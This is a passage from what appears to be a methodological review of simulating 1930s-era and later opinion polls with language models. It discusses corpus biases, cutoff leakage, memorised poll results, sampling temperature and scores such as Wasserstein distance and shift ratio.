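Chat training also shifts the period a model reflects. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, Breen (2026) tested Talkie before its release and found that the base model represents the 1920s well, while the chat version is closer to late-Victorian polite society, as one might expect given that its chat training included an etiquette book from 1859.

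The choice of version should depend on how the researcher plans to collect answers. When Underwood and colleagues tested which of several given answers Talkie assigned the highest probability, the base version was right on 44% of knowledge questions and the chat version on 25%. When the models had to write their own passages, the chat version scored 33 and the base version 13. So a researcher who reads off the probabilities of "yes" and "no" should probably use the base version, with a prompt that ends in an unfinished sentence, as Argyle and colleagues did with GPT-3. A researcher who wants written answers needs the chat version and has to accept its old-fashioned politeness.

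### What scanning errors cost

Software converted nearly all of these models' training text from photographs of pages. Older software makes many errors, especially on pages with complicated layouts or poor print. Levine and colleagues trained models on machine-read and human-typed versions of the same texts. With equal computation, the models trained on machine-read text reached only 30% of the performance of those trained on human-typed text. Using simple rules to remove obvious rubbish raised that to about 70%. Newer software reads pages better but sometimes inserts modern facts, so Levine and colleagues are building their own software.

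The damage can be more uneven than an average error rate suggests. Kocur corrected a sample of the Polish corpus by hand and found that only 0.68% of characters were wrong where the text was legible, but 45% of the sampled passages were too damaged to correct. Cleaning can also remove sound text. One of Kocur's filters drops lines that contain few real words, and those lines held about half of the digits in the corpus, because tables and price lists look much like failed scans.

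### Cutoffs and the start of polling

The training text for Talkie-1930, TypewriterLM and the Ranke-4B models for 1913, 1929 and 1933 ends before Gallup's polls began in 1935, so comparing these models with a national poll means asking them about a year from which they have no text.

For Talkie and the 1936 question about working wives, the gap is six years and covers most of the Depression, which George Gallup thought had lowered approval of working wives. If Talkie's figure were too high, the poll couldn't show whether the model misrepresented Americans' views or accurately represented their views from before the Depression's job losses.

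The Ranke-4B models for 1939 and 1946 overlap with the polling era by about four and eleven years, which makes them the most useful period-trained models for this purpose. Because of that overlap, their training text may include newspapers that printed the poll results, so they need the same check for recall as a present-day model.

### How an opinion reaches the training text

A married woman working in a South Carolina cotton mill in 1936 might have thought that wives should be free to earn. Her opinion can influence a model only after passing through several filters, each of which biases a simulated poll.

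Most Americans in the 1930s could write, but educated people wrote far more, while someone who left school at twelve might seldom write anything longer than a shopping list. Training a model on text from the period therefore pushes a simulated poll towards the views of educated people. The direction of the resulting political bias depends on the question. Educated people were less opposed to a woman president, so the simulation would look too liberal on that question. On unions or relief payments, it would probably lean towards employers and taxpayers.

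The training text overrepresents people whose views editors thought worth printing. Breen asked Talkie 70 times for its profession, age and home. The speakers it described were overwhelmingly male and often lived in London, with professions such as physician, journalist and gentleman. Such speakers poorly represent the respondents to an American poll, in both country and class. People also rarely publish articles to say they have no opinion, so simulated polls are likely to have too few "don't knows".

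Even if her union's newsletter printed a letter from her, the letter may not have survived, because libraries keep books and people throw newsletters away. In TypewriterLM's training text, for example, Harvard's books supply 52.7 billion tokens. Records of London's central criminal court, where ordinary people speak in something like their own words, supply 39 million, and a set of political pamphlets supplies 80,000. This filter skews the surviving text towards learned opinion and subjects that scholars collected.

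Training text is also limited to surviving material that someone has scanned and made available to download. Zittrain and colleagues (2025) released the text of 983,004 out-of-copyright volumes in *Institutional Books 1.0*, all scanned by Google from Harvard's collection. The release gives one library's buying habits a large influence. Luo and colleagues used it for nearly all their training text, and many test questions came from it in the benchmark by Underwood and colleagues, who deliberately added books by women and books from Asia. If a model and a benchmark share a source, they may also share a bias that the benchmark won't reveal.

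In Poland, by contrast, the national library holds the best newspapers and magazines of the period, but its system refused automated requests when Kocur was collecting text in 2026, so Kocur's models contain only the periodicals that other libraries had scanned. Quality filters also skew the text. Luo and colleagues kept only Harvard books with high scores for scan quality, and a newspaper page in narrow columns is much harder to scan than a novel. Digitisation therefore tends to bias a simulated poll towards book readers and countries with rich libraries. Göttlich and colleagues report that Ahmad, a speaker at their workshop, warned that historical models may reproduce colonial hierarchies for similar reasons.

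American works published after 1930 may still be under copyright, so developers who want to stay safely within the law leave them out. This excludes the mill worker's letter of 1936 and skews the simulation towards opinions from before the Depression.

**Mixing.** Even if her letter gets through, it joins more than a century of older text. Let wₜ be the share of a model's training text that comes from year t, and Pₜ the share of people who would have said "yes" in that year. If the model simply reflects its whole corpus, its answer is

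P(model) = Σ wₜ × Pₜ, summed over all years.

If opinion rises steadily by r points a year and the training text is on average A years older than the poll, the model's estimate will be r × A points too low. Support for a woman president rose by about 1.2 points a year between 1937 and 1974. At that rate, a model trained on text that was on average ten years older than the poll would underestimate support by about 12 points.

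A model's training text can be much older than its cutoff date. Most of TypewriterLM's text dates from 1800 to 1900, although its cutoff is 1913. Breen asked Talkie 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860. One answer named James Buchanan as president and Lincoln as his likely successor.

The prompt should include a date even for a period-trained model, because it helps, though it doesn't solve the problem. When Underwood and colleagues asked Talkie's chat version for text from particular years between 1831 and 1930, the results read on average as if they were written about 13 years later than requested. Talkie's training text is most plentiful for the later decades, which probably makes its output for earlier years read as too late.

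Mixing also makes it hard to measure change by comparing models with different cutoffs. If a corpus held equal amounts of text from every year since 1800, the years 1940 to 1946 would supply less than 5% of a 1946 model's training text. The model would have to learn the war's whole effect on public opinion from that small share. Comparing it with an earlier model would probably understate the shift in opinion, even if each model is fairly accurate for its own period.

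### The weak decades

*What Do Language Models Know About the Past?* (2026), a conference paper, tested six present-day models on the occupations of the US labour force from 1850 to 2024. It compared their answers with the census, which is much older than polling. The models did well for 1850 to 1880 and for 1950 onwards, but poorly for 1900 to 1940. The pattern held for every model, whatever its size or design, so the paper attributes it to the training text. It argues that copyright restricts the original sources from the early twentieth century and that little has been written about those decades online.

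Copyright explains this pattern only partly. American works published through 1930 are now in the public domain, so copyright should reduce accuracy far more for the 1930s than for the 1900s. It also restricts most sources from the 1950s, for which the models did well. Changes in the labour force may explain some of the pattern. In 1850 most American workers were on farms, so a crude guess comes close. Between 1900 and 1940, workers were leaving farms for factories and offices, so a model that is vague about dates would make large errors.

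*Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a Federal Reserve study, provides some independent evidence of such vagueness. It tested how well language models reproduce past economic statistics. The models reproduced some recent figures precisely but were less accurate on earlier ones. One typical error was to blend a figure with those for earlier and later periods. If models blur opinion in the same way, a simulated trend will be smoother than the real one, and its steep rises will look more gradual.

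Whatever the cause, the weak period includes the first years of national polling. Researchers who build a silicon sample for 1936 should take the mix of occupations from the census, never from the model. This corrects the sample's proportions, but a model that is unreliable on how many people were mill hands may also be unreliable on what mill hands thought.

### Can weights repair the training text?

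Survey researchers would correct these known biases with weights, as Varnum suggested doing for the overrepresentation of elites in old text.

The reply is right for groups that wrote less than their share but still wrote a fair amount, such as educated women. Because their books and letters exist, a prompt can elicit their views, and weighting can count those views in proportion to the group's size.

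It breaks down for groups that left almost nothing. Suppose farm labourers make up 30% of a population and 3% of the training text. In reality, 70% of them support some policy, against 40% of everyone else, so true support is

0.30 × 70 + 0.70 × 40 = 49%.

The model, whose text about labourers comes mostly from landowners, novelists and reformers, puts their support at 45%. Left to the mix in its training text, the model gives

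0.03 × 45 + 0.97 × 40 = 40.2%.

With the right weights, it gives

0.30 × 45 + 0.70 × 40 = 41.5%.

The weights have removed about one point of a nine-point error. The remaining 7.5 points are the labourers' share of the population multiplied by the error in their simulated views (0.30 × 25), and no choice of weights will reduce them.

A small amount of text from a group can be even less representative than its size suggests. The few labourers who published were often preachers, organisers or people who had left the fields, so weighting their writing heavily means using their views to represent everyone who stayed.

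A defender of weighting could argue that a model might infer labourers' views fairly well from those of small tenants, servants and mill hands, even without any text written by labourers. This is possible, and where polls exist, researchers can check it by comparing labourers' answers in the microdata of a 1930s poll with the model's answers for labourers. This is a stricter test than comparing topline results, because errors for different groups can cancel out in a total.

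Gallup's early samples over-represented men and educated people, as did printed text. A model that mainly reflects educated men could match the raw poll closely just because the two share this bias. Weighting the poll makes the test fairer but only partly removes this risk.

One advantage of present-day models over period-trained ones is that their training text can include the memories of people who wrote little. Historians have spent decades collecting these memories, and interviews with former mill workers or sharecroppers are in print and online. A researcher who uses a strict cutoff to remove hindsight also loses this testimony. However, people who look back on the 1930s tell the story with later events in mind, and some of them have changed their views since.

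Neither kind of model can be checked on the views of some groups. Many polls of the 1930s included no Black Southerners, and Southern Black farmworkers also had very little chance to publish. A model will still produce a percentage for them if asked, but there is no poll of their views to compare it with.

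## Checking for later knowledge and remembered poll results

A simulation can match a poll without representing anyone's opinion. In August 1937, Gallup found that 33% of Americans said they would vote for a woman for president. A present-day model's training text covers the women who later worked in war factories and led governments, which may raise its estimate for 1937. Modern norms may raise it too, because developers train chat models not to sound prejudiced. The model may also simply reproduce the 33% from memory, since the figure is in print and online, and this fault is the hardest to notice because the answer is right.

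Errors can also cancel out. A model that exaggerates the prejudice of the 1930s but also adds some modern tolerance could arrive at 33% by luck. Comparing percentages is therefore not enough, and each kind of error requires a separate test.

### Events after the cutoff

A period-trained model should contain nothing from after its cutoff, which makes leaked facts fairly easy to look for. Luo and colleagues took 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines, gave several models each description with its year, and measured how improbable the text was for each model. Their measure of this "surprise" is

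bits per byte = −log₂ P(text) / length of the text in bytes,

where P(text) is the probability the model gives to the description and year, and a byte is about one letter. For example, a 100-letter description with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰ scores 1.2. Text that resembles the training text scores low.

The scores of the period-trained models start to climb around their cutoffs and stay higher afterwards. The scores of Llama-3.1-8B, a present-day model, stay roughly flat across the same decades. Luo and colleagues also divided each model's average after its own cutoff by its average before. (TimeCapsuleLLM and Mr. Chatterbox are small models trained on nineteenth-century British text.)

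| Model | Cutoff | Bits per byte before cutoff | Bits per byte after cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.671 | 2.254 | 1.35 |
| GPT-1900, base | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| Talkie-1930, base | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

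The table doesn't show that a higher ratio means a cleaner cutoff. Talkie's ratio is among the highest, yet Luo and colleagues report that it correctly identified who was US president in 1936. Llama's figure is based on only 38 later events. TimeCapsuleLLM has the earliest cutoff but the lowest ratio, probably because it is so weak that it also assigns low probability to events before 1875. Descriptions of later events also use later vocabulary, which raises the ratio whether or not some facts have leaked. If a model has learned about ten out of a thousand events, the average hardly changes. Luo and colleagues agree that the measure cannot rule out leakage.

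They therefore also asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. Under the strict rule, an answer counted only if it gave the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question. Talkie's chat version met this rule for 34.5% of events before its cutoff and none after it, which is good evidence that few facts have leaked. The best version of TypewriterLM met it for 6.2% before and 0.1% after, which is much weaker evidence. If text about 5% of the later events had slipped into its training data, a 6.2% success rate would produce only about four correct answers to the 1,168 questions on later events, and the model gave about one.

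The leaks that Luo and colleagues traced probably happened because library catalogues date a series by its first volume. Their filter for old books therefore let in later volumes of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, which began in 1882, and of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. TypewriterLM could then date the founding of the Czechoslovak republic to 1918, and an earlier version could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Dating each volume separately would fix this, which matters for polling because a congressional journal from the 1960s contains opinions as well as facts.

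These tests don't work for a present-day model, whose training text covers nearly every event on the list. One prompt in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* has the model write a one-sentence overview of relevant events, with their years, before it answers. If an overview for 1937 mentions 1942, the model is using later knowledge, but such knowledge may still have affected the answer even if the overview mentions nothing after 1937.

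### Modern style and norms

Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after 1913 may also have leaked into their model. Testing the model against a list of events will not reveal these values, and researchers have mostly looked for modern influence in prose instead.

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens had GPT-4o continue passages from books of 1905 to 1914. A second model, trained to date prose, then estimated when each continuation was written. The researchers compared these estimates with those for genuine passages, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. GPT-4o scored 0.310 when the prompt contained one example of period prose and 0.350 when it contained twenty, so more examples didn't help. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006. The present-day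 model GPT-4o-mini scored 0.002 after fine-tuning on about 2,000 period passages.

Fine-tuning was thus enough to get past the dating model, but people were harder to fool. The researchers picked 250 period passages on subjects now understood differently, such as an encyclopedia entry on beriberi from a time when many people blamed the disease on a fungus. They had models answer the questions the passages answered. Experts who judged the answers one at a time found the task difficult and disagreed on about a fifth of them. Other experts then had to pick out the genuine passage when it was shown alongside three models' answers.

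| Source of the text | Judged plausible for 1914 | Picked as genuine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 48% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 64% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 80% | 30% |
| Period book | not judged | 56% |

The experts picked the real passage nearly twice as often as the fine-tuned model's answer. They would have picked the two equally often if the model's answers had been indistinguishable from period prose. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens tentatively concluded that reliable simulation may require training on period text from the start.

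The part of this result about prompting is dated. When Underwood and colleagues ran the *Chronologic* benchmark in 2026, GPT-4o's texts read on average as if written 79 years too late, compared with four years for GPT-6 Astra. But a classifier trained to tell real period text from machine imitations still gave GPT-6 Astra only 24 points out of 100. Style tests are also of little use for evaluating simulated polls, because an answer of "no" has no style to judge.

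*Chronologic* comes closer to testing outlook. Its questions, drawn from 187 texts, ask a model to fill gaps in a text, to write a passage or a line of dialogue, or to show knowledge and inference, which includes declining questions that nobody could have answered at the time. Each question has three to seven wrong answers, some of them from other people of the same era. One question asks how central the British official Macaulay was to Western education in India, as the nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have answered in 1922. Basu credited Indians, who founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's minute. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 colonial government report that credits Macaulay. A silicon sample has to make a similar distinction when it simulates a banker and a mill hand in the same year.

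Underwood and colleagues scored the models in two ways. For models whose probabilities they could measure, they checked whether the model gave the real answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. They also had models write their own answers, which a Claude model compared with the real one. For the 346 hardest questions, the Claude model compared each written answer with several real and wrong answers to place it on a scale.

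| Model | Real answer most probable: gaps / passages / knowledge | Free writing: gaps / passages / knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, base | 39.5 / 24.9 / 44.0 | 1.5 / 12.6 / 20.3 |
| Talkie-1930, chat | 37.4 / 23.8 / 25.1 | 6.3 / 32.9 / 22.6 |
| Talkie's modern twin, base | 18.2 / 13.6 / 34.1 | not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (chat version for writing) | 10.8 / 8.8 / 38.0 | 19.1 / 20.2 / 50.2 |
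| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | 93.0 / 71.4 / 96.1 |

Talkie leads when models are scored by the probability they give to answers, largely because wording decides how probable a long answer is. A model trained on modern text tends to give a higher probability to a wrong answer in modern English than to a right one in the English of 1880, and some modern models did worse than guessing. The fairest comparison is with Talkie's twin, which differs only in its training text and trails by 21 points on gaps and 10 on knowledge. When models write their own answers, the results depend on following instructions and reasoning, and the commercial models are far better at both. The commercial models' probabilities are hard to measure, so Talkie's lead on probability is only over other open models.

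A poll percentage measures how common an answer was, so the probability score is the more relevant of the two. If a model writes one convincing reply for a Kansas farmer, we still don't know how many Kansas farmers would have given it. But even the best probability scores are low, and Underwood and colleagues think no model is yet accurate enough to be a firm basis for research on how common an attitude was.

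### Checks for remembered polls

Underwood and colleagues also checked whether models had memorised their sources. They hid obscure names in 60 passages from 16 of the books, and four models guessed none of them in 240 attempts. This is reassuring for little-known books, but memorisation is most likely for text that people often quote online, such as the best-known Gallup results.

One way to check whether a model remembers poll results is to ask it for the published figures. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, asked three models for the published results of six sets of survey questions, naming the survey each time and allowing "unknown" as an answer. The models declined all 180 times. When Doudkin removed the "unknown" option and demanded a best recollection, two models gave figures. On average, these were 0.5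 and 1.6 percentage points closer to the published results than the models' ordinary estimates, but they did not reproduce the published table. In one survey, for example, 3.9% of people had been victims of a crime; the ordinary estimate was 8.4% and the recollection 10.1%.

A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned a poll result, and so is a failure to recite the question. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), none of 37 models reproduced more than 4.7% of a Lithuanian questionnaire's items nearly word for word, but a model that can't reproduce a question's wording may still have learned the result.

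A correct answer isn't proof of recall either. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes giving a model only a company and a date, with no news, and asking which way the outcome went. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, put similar questions about past economic growth to models trained only on earlier text. These models could not have known the outcomes, yet they scored up to 0.64 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1, because general patterns about dates and eras carry some information. Most present-day models beat this baseline, which is much better evidence of memory than beating 0.5. For the 1937 poll, a suitable baseline is Talkie's answer to the same question, since its training text should stop seven years before the poll.

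If a family of models has several cutoffs, a researcher can also estimate how much later text helps. Let E be the estimate of a version trained before the poll and L the estimate of a later version. The researcher then fits

poll result = a + b × E + c × (L − E)

across many questions. A clearly positive c means that later text improved the match. *DatedGPT* (2026) used this method on stock returns and found that later training inflated the models' predictive performance. For polls, c would combine recall with knowledge of later events. The method also requires one version of the model from before the poll and another from after it. Ranke-4B's cutoffs would allow this for polls from 1935 to 1946, and the families with yearly cutoffs would allow it for polls since about 2000.

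Even a model that remembers a result may not use it. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) used GPT-6 Luna to forecast a survey index from economic data and headlines with the dates removed. The model could still give the index's value from memory to within 2.2 points on average. If the forecasts had drawn on this memory, they would have been too high in months when the remembered value was too high. There was no sign of this, as a one-point memory error had an estimated effect of −0.13 points on the forecast, with a standard error of 0.12. A poll researcher could adapt the test by asking the model for Gallup's figures, noting which ones it gets wrong, and checking whether the simulation makes the same errors.

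### Results nobody published

Microdata allow a stronger check, because a model's training data may well include the national result for 1937 but are unlikely to include the result for farm women under 40 in the Midwest. Doudkin calculated unpublished results of this kind from a 2024 US survey, for three groups defined by sex, age, region and education, and asked simulated respondents to give a probability for each answer.

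| Average error, in percentage points | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Published national result | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Three unpublished groups | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Using the national result for all three groups | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The error nearly doubled, and using the national figures for every group would have been at least as accurate. Recall may not explain the whole increase, because Doudkin deliberately chose groups that differed sharply from the nation. In a follow-up with thirty more varied groups, two models missed by 6.1 and 5.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the national figures. On a question about media use, two of four models were more accurate than the national figures. The models therefore contain some information about groups, but often not enough to improve on the published national figures. Doudkin has a commercial interest in simulated panels, and these results are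 evidence against the way companies usually validate them.

This check suits Gallup's early polls, but the groups within each poll are small. If 50 people in a group answered and a third of them said "yes", the standard error is 6.7 percentage points, so a researcher needs to test many groups or pool several polls. The baseline should use the poll's overall result as the prediction for every group.

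Rewording the question is easier but shows less. Doudkin reworded the answer options for the same three groups, so that "visited an emergency room" became "went to a hospital emergency department", and the average error fell slightly, from 8.1 to 7.3 points. The models were evidently not relying on the exact phrasing. But these results had never been published, so the models could not have remembered them, and a model that does remember a famous result may recognise it in any wording. The wording of an old poll may also have affected the real answers. If Gallup's phrase "if she was qualified in every other respect" did so, a model could be right to change its estimate when the phrase is removed.

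### Holding out years and using new polls

Some researchers avoid the surveys most likely to be in the training text. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) used only the General Social Survey (GSS) waves from 2016 to 2024 for this reason, which lowers the risk without removing it. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) added a German election survey from 2025 to older ones from 2016 and 2017. The newer survey is safer because several of the models were trained on text that appeared before the interviews. By contrast, *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) keeps the three quarters of questions that each model predicts best when given no year. This ensures some knowledge of the subject but can also favour questions whose results the model has memorised.

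Leaving 1937 out of the prompt or the fine-tuning data doesn't keep the 1937 poll from a present-day model if the poll was in its original training text. A model trained only on text from before 1935 has no Gallup polls in its training data, but such models have other weaknesses.

Comparing a model's accuracy on old polls with its accuracy on polls taken after its training gives a rough idea of how much recall helps. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the best model tested was as accurate on the GSS as a random sample of 345 people. The equivalent sample was 13 to 79 people on six other survey programmes and 49 on new polls. Differences in country and subject may explain part of the gap, but recall may also be inflating accuracy on the GSS, which is otherwise the best American series for testing trends because its wording is fixed. It would be cleaner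 to ask the public the old questions again, word for word, and test the model on both sets of results.

### When recall does harm

Recall is harmless if someone only wants to know what Gallup found in 1937, because the remembered figure can be checked against the archive. But recall invalidates a claim about a question that no pollster ever asked. The main evidence for such an estimate is the model's success on other questions, and recalled answers don't show how well the model infers opinion.

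Suppose a model recalls a share m of the test questions and misses those by 1 point on average, while it misses the rest by 11 points. The average error in the test is

m × 1 + (1 − m) × 11.

If m is 60%, the average error is 5 points. On new questions that pollsters never asked, m is zero and the error is 11 points, more than double what the researcher would expect from that average.

Retrodiction between two polls on the same question is a less extreme case. A model that recalls both polls has information about the years between them, but so does a straight line drawn from one to the other. Among people with an opinion, 52% would vote for a woman for president in 1949 and 58% in 1969. A straight line between those polls gives 54% for 1955, which matches the 1955 poll, so a correct answer from a model would show very little. Retrodicting 1969 from the 1955 and 1974 polls is a much better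 test, because a straight line gives 73% and the 1969 poll found 58%. An answer close to 58% would be evidence that the model can do more than interpolate, unless it had also memorised the 1969 poll.

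## Drawing answers from the model and scoring them

A researcher has to choose how to get percentages from a language model, and that choice can change the estimate more than switching from a weak model to a strong one.

### Three ways to get percentages

In one World Values Survey question, respondents rate army rule as a way of governing Bangladesh by picking one of four answers, from "very good" to "very bad".

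A researcher using a silicon sample can collect one answer from each simulated respondent and count the answers, or read the probability the model gives each option for each respondent. Averaging these probabilities over the sample should give the same result as collecting a very large number of single answers, without the random error of sampling.

Researchers can also ask the model to state the distribution of answers directly, without simulating individuals. Saha and colleagues' prompt gives the country, year, question and options, and tells the model to return a percentage for each option.

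Some researchers combine these methods. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), for example, has each simulated respondent state a distribution and then averages them.

When a model answers one by one, the result also depends on its temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are. If the model gives option k the probability pₖ, then at temperature T it picks that option with probability

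pₖ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T), summed over all options j.

At a temperature of 1, a 60–40 split stays 60–40. At 0.3, it becomes about 79–21. A researcher may set the temperature to 0 to make the results repeatable, but every simulated respondent then gives the majority answer. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that lowering the temperature increased the error for every type of prompt tested.

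### Which way is most accurate

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, first tested models on a case where the prompt contained the right answer. They stated the chance that a biased coin would land heads and had the models simulate a flip. The probabilities the models gave to "heads" and "tails" were far from the stated chance. The results were much closer when the models wrote out the distribution or a run of 30 flips.

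They then tried all three formats on survey questions about politics and values, and on people's ratings of 235 books by how likely they were to read them. They scored the results by total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match (0 is a perfect match).

| Model | Stated distribution | Run of 30 answers | Option probabilities |
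|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

The option probabilities had a larger error than giving every option an equal share, which requires no knowledge of opinion and has an error of 0.363. The models put nearly all the probability on one or two answers. Adjusting the temperature lowered GPT-4's error from 0.550 to 0.273, so much of it came from overconfidence, but the same adjustment barely helped Llama. The runs of 30 answers also include sampling error, since even 30 random draws from the true distribution would miss it by 0.115.

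All five are chat models, so the result is weak evidence against reading probabilities from a base model such as the base version of Talkie-1930, which may not be able to follow a request for percentages anyway.

Even the best scores are modest. On the two American sets of questions, GPT-4's stated distributions scored 0.204, and crowd workers who guessed other people's opinions scored 0.250. Meister and colleagues point out that nobody would base a social survey on the crowd workers' guesses. Most models did better when the prompt included the real results for five similar questions. A historian could do the same with other polls from the target year, provided the comparison method also uses those polls.

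Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared stated distributions with individual answers more directly in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*. They took 84 policy questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans and divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender. For each of the 1,680 combinations of question and group, they asked GPT-4o mini for a distribution of answers, and separately asked it 20 times to answer as one random member of the group.

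The stated distribution was closer to the real one than the individual answers were in 77% of combinations, and its average answer was closer in 73%. The individual answers varied far too little, and often all 20 were identical. This lack of variation helped only when the real group was nearly unanimous, because the stated distributions tended to be slightly too spread out.

The comparison is a little unfair to silicon sampling, because the 20 prompts for each group were also identical. Prompts that gave each simulated respondent a different age, job and church would probably have produced more variety. Both studies also used models that are now old, and tested them on recent opinion. Still, the stated distribution has a further advantage for questions that no pollster asked, because its error is partly predictable. Gong and colleagues could predict about half of the variation in that error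 on new questions from the wording and the group alone, but none of the variation in the error of the individual answers.

For a topline, the stated distribution is the best default with a chat model. Option probabilities are also worth collecting where they are available. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) measures how often the two methods disagree even about which answer is most common, and the simulated result for a question deserves less trust when they do.

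### What is lost without individuals

A stated distribution for 1937 might give the share of Americans who would vote for a woman for president and the share who approved of working wives, but not the share who held both views. A researcher also can't ask a follow-up question, or show half of the respondents a campaign message and see who changes their mind. Meister and colleagues note that a program could draw random answers from a stated distribution, but drawing each answer separately would make every pair of opinions unrelated.

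The researcher can preserve differences between groups by asking for one distribution per group and combining the distributions with census weights, using the same sum as for a silicon sample.

The value of simulating individuals depends on how realistic they are. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tested six models on two American surveys and found that a silicon sample can match the answers to each question without matching the combinations of answers that real people give. Adding randomness does not work well as a fix. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found that raising the temperature and similar remedies made simulated people so inconsistent that their opinions changed about twice as much as humans' did when the survey was repeated. Simulating individuals is worthwhile when the research question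 is about how opinions combine, and the test must then score those combinations too.

### What each score measures

Let pₖ be the share of real respondents who chose option k, qₖ the model's share, and K the number of options. The simplest score is the mean absolute error:

MAE = (1/K) × Σ |pₖ − qₖ|, summed over all options.

Mean absolute error (MAE) is easy to read, but it doesn't account for the order of the answers. Suppose a question has four options and a model wrongly shifts 20 percentage points of responses from "very bad" to "fairly bad". The MAE is 10 points. If the model shifts them to "very good" instead, the MAE is still 10 points, although the mistake is much worse.

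The Wasserstein distance takes the order into account. It uses cumulative shares, where F(j) is the share of people who chose option j or any option before it:

W = (1/(K − 1)) × Σ |Fp(j) − Fq(j)|, summed over j = 1 to K − 1.

W is 0 for identical distributions and 1 if everyone moves from one end of the scale to the other. In the example, moving 20 percentage points by one step gives W = 0.067, and moving them by three steps gives 0.20. "Don't know" has no position on the scale, so the researcher has to leave it out of W and score it separately.

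A model can put the average opinion in the right place and still make the public too uniform or too divided. The variance ratio measures this:

variance ratio = variance of the simulated answers / variance of the real answers,

with the options numbered 1 to K. A ratio below 1 means that the simulated public is too uniform.

For change over time, the observed shift is the Wasserstein distance between two years' survey answers, and the simulated shift is the distance between the model's answers for the same two years. Saha and colleagues divide one by the other:

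shift ratio = simulated shift / observed shift.

A ratio of 1 means that the model changed its answers by as much as the public did.

| Claim | Score that supports it |
|---|---|
| This share of the public chose each answer in that year | Mean absolute error |
| The public stood at about this point on the scale | Wasserstein distance |
| The public was this divided | Variance ratio, with a small Wasserstein distance |
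| Opinion moved by this much between two years | Shift ratio, with a check of direction |
| This person would have given this answer | Agreement with individual respondents |

Published scores are not always on the same scale. The Wasserstein distance cannot be smaller than the difference between the two averages, yet Gong and colleagues report a mean distance of 0.090 and a mean difference in averages of 0.147, so they must have scaled the two differently. Anyone who compares studies should recalculate the scores from the percentages where possible.

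### Army rule in Bangladesh

Between 1996 and 2018 the share of Bangladeshis who thought army rule good or fairly good rose from 6.8% to 39.0%.

| Answer | 1996 | 2018 | Cumulative, 1996 | Cumulative, 2018 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% | 1.0 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% | 6.8 | 39.0 | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% | 29.9 | 61.2 | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

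The differences sum to 75.6 points. Dividing by the three steps of the scale gives 25.2 points, so the observed shift is 0.252.

"Very bad" was the most common answer in both years, so a test that used only the most common answer would have recorded no change. Saha and colleagues found that the most common answer stayed the same in 68% of the cases where opinion had shifted noticeably.

Now suppose a model gives 4, 14, 30 and 52% for 1996 and 10, 20, 30 and 40% for 2018. Its cumulative shares rise by 6, 12 and 12 points, giving a simulated shift of 0.10. The shift ratio is 0.10 / 0.252, or about 0.40, so the model reproduces about two-fifths of the real change.

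| Score for the invented model | 1996 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 9.1 points | 4.5 points |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.108 | 0.044 |
| Variance ratio | 1.78 | 0.87 |

The model does well on 2018, but the 1996 column shows that it makes the public of that year much more divided than it was, as if its answers included some later opinion. A researcher who tested only 2018 would miss this error.

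The shift ratio ignores direction, so a model that moved opinion 0.10 the wrong way would also score 0.40. Saha and colleagues therefore use cosine similarity to compare the survey's cumulative differences (12.1, 32.2, 31.3) with the model's (6, 12, 12). Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Here it is 0.997.

The ratio is also unreliable when the observed shift is small, because sampling error alone can make two polls differ. Random draws from the model can likewise make two simulated years differ, so 20 simulated respondents per year are far too few. If a model gives identical answers for both years, the ratio is zero and should be included in the average. Saha and colleagues leave such cases out of their main figures, which makes the models look better, but they also report the ratio with those cases included.

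### Baselines a simulation has to beat

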